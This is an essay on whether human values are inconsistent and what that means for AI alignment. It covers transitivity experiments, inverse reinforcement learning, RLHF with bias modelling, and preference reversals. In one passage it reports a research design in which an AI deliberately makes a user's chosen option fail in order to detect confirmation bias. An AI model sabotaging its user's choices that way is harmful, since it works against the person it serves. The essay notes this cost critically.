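# Descriptive and normative readings of the claim that human values are inconsistent

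## What it means to say that human values are inconsistent

AI alignment is the branch of AI research that tries to make AI systems act in accordance with human intentions or values. One common argument holds that the project cannot succeed, because of what human values are like:

1. Human values are inconsistent.
2. Alignment needs a consistent target.
3. So alignment fails, however good the engineering.

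People who say that human values are inconsistent mean different things by it. The essay *Beyond Alignment* (2025) objects that alignment presupposes fixed values, while preferences are "dynamic, internally inconsistent, and context-dependent". Spizzirri (2025), in *The Specification Trap*, starts from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that liberty, mercy, honesty and other basic values have no common measure. If Berlin is right, Spizzirri argues, no consistent formula can represent human values completely. Anyone who writes one must weight the values arbitrarily, switch between rankings from one context to the next, or leave out part of what people value. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, objects that a target for alignment would have to specify human intentions that are "contested, internally conflicting, and changing over time", but grants that people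 can build useful systems despite the inconsistency.

The sentence "human values are inconsistent" can mean two different things. On the descriptive reading, it means that people's choices or answers violate a rule of consistency, which an experimenter can check. On the normative reading, it means that what people value, or would value on reflection, conflicts or contradicts itself. Evidence for the descriptive reading does not automatically support the normative one. If a pupil adds up a column of figures three times and gets three totals, the pupil's answers are inconsistent, but this does not show that arithmetic is inconsistent. Whether values are like arithmetic in this respect is a further question.

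### Preferences, values and utility functions

A preference is an attitude that ranks one option against another, as when someone prefers a job in the city to a job in the country. A value, such as honesty or free time, is something a person treats as a reason for such a preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) similarly distinguishes "total" preferences, a person's verdicts all things considered, from "partial" preferences, which compare options in only one respect and which philosophers often treat as reasons.

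Alignment researchers tend to conflate the descriptive and normative readings. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes and disputes a dominant practice of treating preferences as an adequate representation of human values. Anyone who follows that practice will count inconsistency in a person's preferences as inconsistency in her values, and so will move from the descriptive reading to the normative one without noticing that the step needs an argument.

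A utility function assigns a number to every option, so that a person prefers $X$ to $Y$ exactly when $u(X) > u(Y)$. For a gamble, the number is the expected utility: the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Not every set of preferences has such a function. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that preferences over gambles have one if they satisfy four conditions, the coherence axioms:

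- *Completeness*: of any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. Someone who can neither rank the loss of the pyramids at Giza against the extinction of the giant panda nor call them equally bad violates it.
- *Transitivity*: if she prefers $X$ to $Y$ and $Y$ to $Z$, she prefers $X$ to $Z$. Someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water must prefer tea to water.
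- *Independence*: if she prefers $X$ to $Y$, she also prefers a chance of $X$ to an equal chance of $Y$, when both gambles otherwise give the same thing. Someone who would rather visit Rome than Oslo should rather have a one-in-ten chance of Rome than a one-in-ten chance of Oslo.
- *Continuity*: if she prefers $X$ to $Y$ and $Y$ to $Z$, some gamble between $X$ and $Z$ is exactly as good to her as $Y$. Someone who prefers two pounds to one pound and one pound to death, but would accept no risk of death, however tiny, for the extra pound, violates it.

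People do break these rules. The best-known violation of independence comes from experiments that the economist Maurice Allais ran in the 1950s, which Nurmi, in *Making sense of intransitivity, incompleteness and discontinuity of preferences*, sets out with the figures. Most of Allais's subjects chose a certain one million over a gamble that gave five million with probability 0.10, one million with probability 0.89 and nothing with probability 0.01. Most also chose a 0.10 chance of five million over a 0.11 chance of one million. If they were maximising expected utility, their first choice would mean that

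$$0.11\,u(1\text{m}) > 0.10\,u(5\text{m}) + 0.01\,u(0),$$

and their second choice would mean the exact opposite. No assignment of utilities to the sums of money fits both.

### Three jobs

A simpler case needs no gambles. Someone is choosing between three jobs and scores each from 1 to 3 on pay, meaning and free time, with 3 the best:

| Job | Pay | Meaning | Free time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
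| B | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 3 |

She compares two jobs at a time and picks whichever is better on at least two of the three criteria. B beats A on meaning and free time, C beats B on pay and free time, and A beats C on pay and meaning. Her preferences form a cycle, so no utility function can represent them. It would need $u(B) > u(A)$, $u(C) > u(B)$ and $u(A) > u(C)$, which would make $u(A)$ greater than itself. Nurmi gets the same cycle from an example in which an observer ranks three universities on research, teaching and outside impact.

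May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, argued that people who judge by numerous criteria will produce such circles. Bar-Hillel and Margalit (1988), in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?*, recount the experiment he offered as evidence. May asked 62 college students to compare three imaginary marriage partners, two at a time. One was very intelligent, plain and well off; one was intelligent, very good-looking and poor; one was fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich. Seventeen students chose in a circle, all in the direction given by the two-out-of-three rule. The other 45 ranked the partners without a circle, 21 of them from most to least intelligent. The experiment was informal and the choices hypothetical, so it is weak evidence of how common circles are, but it does show that some people choose as the job-seeker does.

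### Four readings of the cycle

What lies behind her three answers? There are at least four possibilities.

She may have a stable ranking and have slipped. Suppose pay is what she cares about, so that her real order is A, C, B. Two of her answers fit it, and the third, B over A, was a mistake: she was tired, or misread the salary. Alignment researchers have a standard formula for noisy choice of this kind, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call Boltzmann rationality. The probability of choosing an option is proportional to the exponential of its utility, so for two jobs

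$$P(B \text{ over } A) = \frac{e^{\beta U(B)}}{e^{\beta U(A)} + e^{\beta U(B)}},$$

where $\beta$ measures how reliably her choices follow her utilities. Small differences in utility produce many slips and large ones produce few.

This version of the slip reading does not fit May's results. If her three answers are independent, the probability of the circle is the product of three such fractions. Its numerator is $e^{\beta(U(A)+U(B)+U(C))}$, and the reverse circle (A over B, B over C, C over A) has the same numerator and the same denominators. So people who slip in this way should go round in either direction equally often, whatever their utilities. All seventeen of May's students who went round in a circle went the same way, which would have a probability of about one in 65,000 under this reading.

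That does not rule out slips in general. A student who ranks the partners by any single attribute needs only one slip to fall into the circle May saw, and two to fall into its reverse. The Boltzmann formula makes the two circles equally likely because the single slip has to happen on the pair that is furthest apart. If students slip at the same rate on every pair, the circle May saw is more likely. Slips may also explain later experiments. The psychologist Amos Tversky reported in 1969 that a sizeable group of subjects chose in circles among gambles. *Risky decision making*, a paper on tests of transitivity, concludes that his evidence and some that followed it are indecisive, because people with transitive preferences who sometimes err could have produced the same data.

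She may instead have had no ranking before she was asked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some writers think people construct their overall preferences when someone asks for them. On this view, "A or B?" happened to make her think of meaning and free time, while "A or C?" made her think of pay. The two accounts predict different results if the experimenter asks her many times. If she has a ranking but sometimes makes mistakes, the errors should average out and reveal the ranking. If she constructs each answer on the spot, the average will mostly reflect how the experimenter presented the questions.

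Or she may know quite well what she values, but no job on offer gives her all of it. She then faces a value conflict, and two-out-of-three is her rule for handling it. Her ranking on each criterion is consistent, and the circle appears only when she combines the three rankings. The rule is also more reasonable than the circle makes it look. Bar-Hillel and Margalit ask the reader to imagine two options compared on twelve equally important dimensions, with one ahead on eleven. Almost anyone would call that one better, yet the rule "choose whatever wins on eleven of twelve" can also produce a circle once there are twelve options.

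Adding up the scores would not give her a better rule, because every job gets six points. She would need unequal weights to separate the jobs, and she cannot get those weights from the scores. The difficulty is general if she can only rank the jobs on each criterion, without knowing how large the gaps are. Steedman and Krause proved in 1986 that no rule for combining such rankings meets four plausible-looking conditions and also produces a complete and transitive overall ranking.

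The last possibility is that she is committed to principles that cannot all hold. Say she believes that a job which is better on two of three equally important counts is better overall, and also that "better than" never runs in a circle. No ranking of A, B and C satisfies both beliefs. This contradiction is easy to confuse with a value conflict, but it can remain after the conflict is resolved. If an employer offered her a fourth job that scored 3 on everything, her value conflict would be over, because she could have the pay, the meaning and the free time together. Her principles would still contradict each other, because she would still have to rank A, B and C against each other below the new job. To resolve the contradiction, she has to give up or amend a principle.

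Saying that she slipped or improvised her answers explains her behaviour but leaves open whether anything is wrong with her values. Saying that her values conflict or are contradictory is a claim about the values themselves. All four explanations fit the same three answers, so the circle in those answers is not enough to establish the common argument's first premise in the sense the argument needs.

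### Three senses of "normative"

The word "normative" is itself slippery here, and a good deal of confusion comes from using it for three questions at once.

In one sense, a person's values are what she would endorse on reflection. These are her considered preferences, the ones that would remain after she compared her three answers side by side, with time to think and accurate information about the jobs. The normative reading of the claim that human values are inconsistent uses "values" in this sense.

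Another is what is in fact valuable. Perhaps free time matters more than pay whatever she thinks, in which case she could reflect carefully and still be wrong. Berlin's thesis, as Spizzirri presents it, is about value in this sense. It concerns the structure of value and does not depend on anyone being ignorant or irrational. Philosophers disagree about whether such facts exist.

Economists and decision theorists often treat transitivity as a condition of being rational, whatever a person's preferences are about. The most famous argument for it is the money pump, in which a trader charges someone with circular preferences a small fee for each swap until she has what she started with but less money.

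Whether a person would endorse her preferences does not settle whether they are rational, and neither answer settles whether they are good. A miser who ranks every job by pay alone has transitive preferences and may endorse them after long thought, but most people would still say that he has missed something of value. Bar-Hillel and Margalit hold that in some settings a person could be fully aware that her choices are circular, reflect on this at length and feel no embarrassment. They accept transitivity as a serious requirement but deny that it always overrides other considerations. The decision theorist Fishburn goes further and calls the aversion to cyclic preferences in individuals unjustified, because he believes reasonable people sometimes have cyclic preferences that reflect their true feelings.

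### One person, at one time

Großmann writes of intentions that are contested, internally conflicting and changing. This phrase combines three problems, and only internal conflict is the inconsistency at issue here.

Values are contested when people disagree about them. This is understandably confused with inconsistency, because the mathematics can be identical. If three voters take the place of pay, meaning and free time, and each ranks the jobs by one column of the table, the result is the voting paradox that Condorcet described in 1785, in which majorities prefer B to A, C to B and A to C. Every voter's ranking is consistent, and only the group's preferences are circular. *Beyond Alignment* moves from inconsistent preferences straight to Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no method of combining different people's rankings meets a short list of reasonable conditions. That theorem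 would apply even if every individual were consistent. In *Is AI Alignment Possible?*, Vinding (2018) argues first that people disagree about values more than they tend to realise, and then, separately, that alignment would run into trouble even with a single person's preferences.

Preferences that change over time are not necessarily intransitive, because transitivity constrains only the preferences someone holds at the same time. A person who would take job A at twenty-five and job C at fifty has changed her mind without violating any axiom. Such changes may still cause trouble for alignment because the values it aims at keep changing, especially if, as Großmann suggests, AI systems alter the values by which people later judge them. In experiments, change is harder to distinguish from intransitivity. If a subject's ranking shifts between sessions, her pooled answers can form a circle even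 if none of her rankings was circular. *Risky decision making* lists such mixtures of true preferences among the possibilities that earlier claims of intransitivity had not properly ruled out.

### Three alignment proposals

The common argument's other premise is that alignment needs a consistent target. This seems plausible in large part because of how researchers have tried to align AI. Three proposals show the range of their approaches.

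Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. A reward function gives states or actions numerical scores that represent what an agent wants. Researchers give an algorithm a record of what someone did, and it searches for the scores that the person's behaviour comes closest to maximising.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge an AI system's outputs, typically by comparing pairs of them. Developers fit a reward model to these judgements and then train the system to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

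Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that AI serve what people would want if they knew more and thought better, where those wants agree. It describes a target but gives no algorithm for finding it. It starts from idealised wants, whereas inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) start from the choices and judgements people actually make.

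## The view that inconsistent choices are errors in pursuing stable values

Inconsistent choices may be less of a problem for inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) than they seem. If people have stable values but make errors in pursuing them, an algorithm that models those errors can infer people's values from their choices. On this view, the descriptive reading is true and the normative reading is mostly false.

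There is a good case for this view, because some inconsistencies are errors that no value could explain. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) retells a famous example from the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman. People read that Linda is 31, outspoken and very bright, studied philosophy and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. They then judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most choose the feminist bank teller, which cannot be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. People who misjudge probabilities will sometimes misjudge which gamble or which job would serve them best.

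In other cases people disown the choice themselves. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, describe someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit and regretting it. A model could predict his smoking very well and still be wrong about what he values. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. She underestimated the work, as people tend to, and it would be a mistake to infer that she enjoys losing sleep over deadlines she then misses.

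Errors also vary with conditions that have nothing to do with what is worth choosing. For example, people show more cognitive biases under time pressure. If someone ranks job A above job B only when she has ten seconds to answer, the time limit is the natural explanation for her ranking.

### Random error and systematic error

The simplest form of the view treats the errors as random. Boltzmann rationality, the formula for noisy choice between two jobs, extends to any set of options:

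$$P(c) \propto e^{\beta\, E[U(c)]}$$

Here $c$ is an option and $E[U(c)]$ is its expected utility. If $\beta$ is zero, the person picks at random. If the expected utilities of two options differ by one unit, she picks the better one 52% of the time when $\beta = 0.1$, 73% when $\beta = 1$ and 95% when $\beta = 3$.

For any two options, the formula gives

$$\ln\frac{P(X)}{P(Y)} = \beta\,\big(E[U(X)] - E[U(Y)]\big).$$

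So the better option is always the likelier one, and the learner can infer the size of the gaps from the choice frequencies. The learner does not need to know $\beta$. If the true value is 1 and the learner assumes 2, it estimates every gap at half its real size, but halving a whole utility function changes no preference, even between gambles. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) shows more generally that the Boltzmann model is robust to any error about $\beta$. Noise does mean that the learner needs more data. Telling a choice rate of 52% from one of 50% takes well over a thousand choices.

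Assuming that choices contain no noise is much riskier. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) finds that a learner that assumes perfect choice is not robust to any misspecification, while one that assumes Boltzmann rationality is robust to many kinds.

Systematic error does not average out as random noise does. Suppose someone would be better off by her own standards with $X$, but a bias leads her to take $Y$ eight times in ten. A learner that models her errors only as noise will infer that she prefers $Y$, and more observations of her choices will strengthen that inference. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) summarises a theorem that assuming Boltzmann rationality leads to the right behaviour in the long run only if people take the best action more often than any other.

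### Ten today or fifteen tomorrow

The standard example of systematic error concerns time. Many people would take \$100 now over \$110 tomorrow, yet would rather have \$110 in 31 days than \$100 in 30. Researchers model this with hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward of size $r$ at a delay of $D$ days has the present value

$$V = \frac{r}{1 + kD},$$

where $k$ measures how steeply the person discounts. Let $k$ be 1 per day, and let her choose between a reward of 10 and a reward of 15 that comes a day later.

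| Days until the smaller reward | Value of 10 | Value of 15, a day later |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 0 | 10 | 7.5 |

A month ahead she prefers the 15, the day before she is indifferent, and on the day itself she takes the 10. One formula with one value of $k$ produces all three rows, so her tastes have not changed in the way that someone's taste in jobs changes between twenty-five and fifty. Her preferences are not intransitive either, but she breaks the rule that a plan should not flip merely because time has passed. Exponential discounting, which multiplies value by the same factor $\gamma$ for every day of delay, always obeys that rule. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, point out that no other form of discounting does.

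Now suppose the 10 is another episode of a television series tonight and the 15 is feeling rested tomorrow. The learner observes her watching the episode on twenty evenings. It also observes her filling in her calendar a month ahead ten times, and each time she schedules an early night. The learner has to estimate how much the episode ($E$) and the rest ($R$) are worth to her.

A learner that ignores delay sees that she chose the episode 20 times out of 30, and infers that she prefers it by $\ln 2/\beta$ and that a third of her choices were mistakes. An AI that acted on this would keep her up. Exponential discounting does not fix the problem. Her evening choices require $\gamma R < E$ and her calendar choices require $\gamma R > E$, so no value of $\gamma$ fits both, and the learner still has to treat some of her choices as noise.

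A learner that models hyperbolic discounting with $k = 1$ can explain her choices without assuming any slips. From the evenings it infers that $E > R/2$, and from the calendar that $R/32 > E/31$. Together these imply that the rest is worth between 1.03 and 2 times as much as the episode (the true figure is 1.5), so the learner should help her get to bed. The conclusion that the rest is worth more depends on the calendar, because the evenings alone would also fit someone who really does like the series better.

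The learner also treats $r$ as what she values and the discount as an error, though her concern for the present could instead be counted as one of her values. This is a normative assumption, and it has to come from somewhere other than her behaviour.

### Alice, Beth and the donut shop

Evans and colleagues turned this kind of reasoning into an algorithm. Their simulated agents look for lunch on a grid of streets, choosing by the Boltzmann formula and discounting hyperbolically. Each restaurant gives some utility on arrival and some a step later, so a nearby donut can tempt even an agent who would get more utility overall from the vegetarian café. A *Naive* agent assumes that she will weigh things in the future as she does now, while a *Sophisticated* agent predicts her future choices correctly. Alice, who is Naive, takes the shortest route to the café, which passes a donut shop, and ends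 up going in. Beth has similar preferences but is Sophisticated, so she takes a longer route to avoid the shop.

The algorithm infers what kind of agent would take such walks. It starts with possible agents who differ in their utilities, their beliefs about which restaurants are open, how noisy their choices are, how steeply they discount, and whether they are Naive or Sophisticated. It then uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of the agents who would have been likely to take the observed route. In one test, an agent ate donuts on two walks out of three and reached the café once, by Beth's detour. The algorithm gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café. A version that didn't model time inconsistency inferred that she preferred donuts and treated the café visit as noise.

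The researchers had no independent fact to check the algorithm's figure of 0.59 against, so they compared it with human judgement. Fifty people saw the same three walks, and 54% of them, give or take 7 points, said that she preferred the café. That is close to the algorithm's figure, but the margin of error includes an even split. In another experiment, 120 people who had already seen evidence that the agent liked the café best rated giving in to temptation as the most plausible explanation of Alice's walk and avoiding temptation as the most plausible explanation of Beth's. Another 71 people, who had not seen such evidence, explained the walks in their own words. They suggested ignorance and plain preference more often than temptation, for example that she had not known the noodle shop was closed or that she liked the second donut shop more. People seem to find a bias most readily when they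 already have some idea of what the person values.

A bias can even help a learner that understands it. *Human irrationality* (2021) has an example with two rewards near a dangerous hole. A rational person avoids the hole whichever reward is larger, so her path does not show which one she wants. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger one.

### Learning the bias from data

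Evans and colleagues specified which biases their algorithm should look for. Nobody has a complete list of human biases, so Shah and colleagues tried to learn them from data along with the rewards. They separated behaviour into a reward function and a planner, the process that turns rewards into actions. This cannot work without further assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Shah and colleagues therefore assumed that people plan in the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the algorithm is given the rewards for some of the tasks or that people plan close to optimally.

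The demonstrators were simulated agents in small grid mazes. Some were optimal, and others were Naive, Sophisticated, short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident, each with and without random noise. The score was the share of the maximum possible reward that an AI would collect by planning perfectly for the rewards it had inferred.

| How the algorithm treats the planner | Average score |
|---|---|
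| Assumes that people are optimal | 67.0% |
| Assumes that people are Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| Learns it, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learns it from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learns it with neither kind of help | 2.6% or less |

Learning the bias worked better than assuming the wrong one, but the bottom row shows how much depended on the added assumptions. Performance also suffered because the neural network that stood in for the planner was only approximate. When the demonstrator was optimal, the learned planners scored about 87%, while an exact planner scored 98.1%. Shah and colleagues called their findings mixed and thought that, for the foreseeable future, AI systems would need some built-in knowledge of human biases as well as data.

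Later work has removed some of these technical obstacles. Schwarzer and colleagues drop the planner and train a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour. They report nearly the best possible scores on Shah's mazes, and good results on simulated robot tasks even when the demonstrations are very poor. Their method needs training examples of behaviour with known rewards, and it needs people to behave later as they did in training. Researchers know the rewards in a robot task because they set the goal themselves, but nobody has comparable data on what a person wants from her work. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study another source of error, inexperience. They observe a learner who acts badly at first and improves over time. They prove that some algorithms can recover her preferences in certain settings, and that no such guarantee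 is possible in others.

Horter and colleagues apply the idea to RLHF by letting $\beta$ vary from one judgement to the next. A language model estimates how likely each judgement is to have been produced by a cognitive bias, and judgements with higher estimates get a lower $\beta$, so they count less. They tested this on a large set of questions about 29 cognitive biases, with simulated human labels that favoured the biased answer three times out of four. A model trained this way gave the unbiased answer 67.6% of the time, against 42.4% before any training. With a fixed $\beta$, the figure fell below 2% for all four values they tried. This is expected from the algebra, since a fixed $\beta$ rescales the rewards without changing which answer gets the higher reward.

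The method depends on how well the language model recognises bias. For the 21 biases it detected with more than 85% accuracy, the trained model improved by over 80 points over ordinary RLHF. For the four it detected at close to chance, the gain was at most one point. Its questions, like the one about Linda, also have right answers, whereas most questions about how to live do not. Horter and colleagues assume that people have true preferences underneath the biased ones. They admit a risk of paternalism, but reply that they reinterpret people's judgements only where long-running psychological experiments have found that people choose less rationally. This reply is persuasive for probability, but less so for a choice between tonight and tomorrow. An experiment can show that someone departs from exponential discounting, but not that she ought to follow it.

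In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) consider a user who repeatedly chooses among options with unknown chances of success, while an observer sees only the choices. Suppose that an option succeeds 40% of the time and the user mistakes half of its failures for successes. It will seem to her to succeed 70% of the time ($0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.5$), and she will behave exactly like an unbiased user whose option really succeeds 70% of the time, so the observer cannot tell the two apart by watching. Confirmation bias is easier to detect if the observer can intervene, because people with this bias dismiss bad news more readily when they are more confident. The observer can make an option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user will give it up, but a biased user who was confident enough at the start will probably keep choosing it. The test requires an AI to sabotage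 its user's choices, and it detects only a distorted view of outcomes. It doesn't address the harder problem of whether she is wrong to want those outcomes.

Knowing the bias exactly may still not be enough to identify a person's values. Skalse and Abate prove that, in almost any environment, a hyperbolic discounter's behaviour fits several reward functions that would call for different behaviour from someone who discounts exponentially, even when the learner has unlimited data and the right model of the bias. The evening choices show how. With $k = 1$, an episode worth 10 against rest worth 15 has an advantage of $10 - 15/2 = 2.5$, and an episode worth 20 against rest worth 35 has an advantage of $20 - 35/2 = 2.5$. Under the Boltzmann formula, she would therefore watch equally often in both cases. But someone who consistently valued tomorrow at 60% of today would watch in the first case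 (10 against 9) and go to bed in the second (20 against 21). Her calendar choices could separate the two cases if the learner may assume, as the theorem does not, that the episode and the rest are worth the same to her a month ahead.

### Bias as a way of saving effort

One explanation for why people pursue stable values badly is that they have limited time and attention for thinking. Resource-rational analysis, an approach in cognitive science, explains biases as the result of using those limited resources well. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to driving. In its model, a driver plans with a simplified picture of the road that contains only some of the objects on it. The value of a picture is the value of driving according to it, minus one for every object it includes. A driver about to overtake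 should include a car in the passing lane, because leaving it out could cause a crash, but should leave out a car parked at the side of the road, because it makes no difference to her plan.

Drivers also have habits of attention. For example, someone who learned to drive in southern California may have learned to ignore ice. Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers with different habits and tried to infer those habits from how they drove. They did well at inferring a habit of ignoring traffic cones, which has minor consequences, but less well at inferring a habit of ignoring parked cars, because the danger made the drivers attend to the cars anyway.

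This supports the error view by explaining why orderly values and biased choices would go together. It also makes "error" less obviously the right word for some of the biases. A driver who leaves the parked car out of her mental picture of the road has used her attention well and made no mistake. An AI with attention to spare could still help her, because she wants to arrive without a crash whether or not she has noticed every car. That goal is an assumption of the model. The model therefore explains how someone with stable goals could look inconsistent, but doesn't establish whether people's goals are stable.

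### The parallel in economics

Economists have a similar problem. They have traditionally judged how well off people are by whether they get what they choose, which is awkward if people choose badly. Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), whom *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) cites, hold that mistakes are systematic and that behaviour can reveal them. In the same year Beshears, Choi, Laibson and Madrian, in *How Are Preferences Revealed?*, distinguished revealed preferences, which make sense of what a person does, from normative preferences, which represent her actual interests. They list five conditions under which the two are likely to come apart:

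- she accepts a default instead of choosing;
- the decision is complex;
- she has little experience of it;
- someone is marketing the options to her;
- the costs and benefits fall at different times.

They also suggest ways to estimate normative preferences, such as requiring people to choose actively or looking at what people settle on after long experience. Their account is structured much like that of Shah and colleagues, with normative preferences in place of the reward function and mistakes in place of the planner.

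In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2009) propose a criterion that counts one option as better for a person than another only if she never picks the other when both are available. Suppose the job-seeker who picks B over A, C over B and A over C takes A when she can have any of the three. She never picks C when A is available, so A is better for her than C. She never picks B when C is available, so C is better than B. The criterion doesn't rank A against B, because she has picked each when the other was available. The circle is gone, and A is the only option with nothing ranked above it. Bernheim and Rangel prove that their criterion never produces a circle, provided that the person chooses something from every set of options.

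However, the criterion often gives no ranking. It cannot rank the episode and the early night, because she picks the episode in the evening but the early night when choosing a month ahead. Bernheim and Rangel let economists discard a choice if there is evidence that the person misunderstood her options. But in the evening she understands what staying up will do to her, so her choice cannot be discarded on that ground.

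### Is there a rational agent inside?

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent*, object that economists who remove the mistakes from people's choices assume that what remains will be consistent. In effect, these economists picture a person as a rational agent inside a psychological shell that distorts what the agent wants. Psychology offers little evidence of such an agent, and better reasoning need not produce consistency. For example, a simple framing effect may lead a cafeteria customer to choose whichever dessert is at the front. Even with perfect logic and full information, he may still find the cake more appealing when it is at the front, without breaking any rule of logic.

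Hyperbolic discounting illustrates this objection well. In an example from Skalse and Abate, a gym membership costs 1, exercising at the next step costs 16, and the benefit one step after that is 30. With $k = 1$, a person deciding whether to join values the plan to join and exercise at $-1 - 16/2 + 30/3 = 1$, so she joins. After joining, she values exercising at $-16 + 30/2 = -1$, so she goes home. She makes no calculation error at either step. Skalse and Abate say that for someone with these preferences, there is no longer an unambiguous sense in which one course of action is better than another. An economist who says that she "really" wants to exercise is therefore favoring her earlier preference over her later one.

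One reply is that many corrections need no inner agent. Someone who walks to a noodle shop that has closed has a false belief, and it is easy to say what she would have done without it. The same is partly true of Alice, who wrongly predicts that she will walk past the donuts. Beth predicts her own choices correctly but discounts as steeply as Alice does. So correcting Alice's false beliefs would make her like Beth without changing how steeply she discounts.

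Bernheim and Rangel can also reply that their criterion uses only choices and assumes nothing about what lies behind them. This is fair, but an economist who discards some choices needs a standard for doing so. The objection has little force if the economist discards choices because they rest on a misunderstanding, but discarding them because they are inconsistent again assumes an inner rational agent.

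The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied in *On the Econ Within* (2016) that economists can correct for people's mistakes without supposing that a perfectly rational agent exists inside them. The question of what the smoker would choose if he were well informed and had time to think is about the smoker himself, in better circumstances. This seems right, but he might choose differently depending on which facts he heard first or how long he thought, and the error view needs those choices to agree.

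## The view that many preferences are formed only when people are asked

Perhaps the smoker's answers would stay inconsistent however carefully someone questioned him, because he has no settled preference. On this view, people often give inconsistent answers because they have to say something and what they say depends on how the question comes up, not because they have made a mistake or their values conflict.

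Some of the earliest survey evidence comes from Converse (1964), *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, which compared the answers that the same Americans gave to the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. The answers correlated only weakly. If people had been changing their minds gradually, answers four years apart would have agreed less than answers two years apart. But on whether the government should leave housing and electric power to private business, the correlation was about the same over both intervals. Converse concluded that a minority had a fixed opinion on this question and that the rest answered as if at random.

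A non-attitude is an answer with no opinion behind it. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies research on non-attitudes to AI training. It notes that people give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and that results can shift dramatically when a survey adds "I don't know" as an option.

A person forms a constructed preference while she answers, from whatever considerations are salient at that moment. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), the psychologist Paul Slovic introduces the idea with a joke about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." The error view treats people like the first umpire, who can be wrong about a real pitch. Slovic thinks the third is often the better model, especially when a decision is complex or unfamiliar.

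### Preference reversals

The classic experiments are about gambling. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed 173 students pairs of imaginary bets such as these:

- a safer bet, with a 99% chance of winning \$4 and a 1% chance of losing \$1;
- a long shot, with a 33% chance of winning \$16 and a 67% chance of losing \$2.

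On average the two bets pay almost the same, \$3.95 and \$3.94. The students said which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each of them. Someone who prefers the safer bet should ask more for it. But 127 of the 173 students put the higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safer bet. Over six pairs, the answers divided like this:

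| | Higher price for the safer bet | Higher price for the long shot |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safer bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the long shot | 3.1% | 45.9% |

If the students had stable rankings and sometimes made mistakes, their choices and prices should have implied roughly the same ranking. Instead, the students were evenly split when choosing between the bets but priced the long shot higher 88% of the time.

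Lichtenstein and Slovic also tested the slip explanation directly. Suppose that a student truly prefers the safer bet with probability $p$, and that he reports the opposite of his preference at one fixed rate when choosing and at another when pricing. Call the four shares in the table $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, reading across each row. Then

$$p(1-p) = \frac{ad - bc}{(a+d)-(b+c)}.$$

For these data the right-hand side is about 0.29, but $p(1-p)$ cannot exceed 0.25 for any probability. Two further experiments also gave impossible values. Indifference doesn't explain the reversals either, because students who reversed had reported preferences as strong as those of students who did not.

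In one of those further experiments, 14 students played for real money. The experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers and urged them to change any that did not reflect their true feelings, but 11 of the 14 still reversed a preference at least once. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same pattern among people betting in Las Vegas.

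The researchers explain the reversals by proposing that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards, usually by too little. A choice between two bets offers no such starting point, so the chances of winning count for more. In a later test reported by Slovic, experimenters replaced cash prizes with things that are harder to price, like a dinner for two or a week's cinema pass, and reversals fell from 41% to 24%.

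Defenders of the error view can accept this explanation and say that choices show what people prefer, while fixing on the prize distorts the prices. A 1990 experiment by Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman seems to support them. Only 10% of the reversals involved circular preferences, and nearly two-thirds arose because people priced the long shot above a sum they would choose over it. But this finding comes from judging prices against choices, and Slovic warns that it does not show that choices are people's true preferences.

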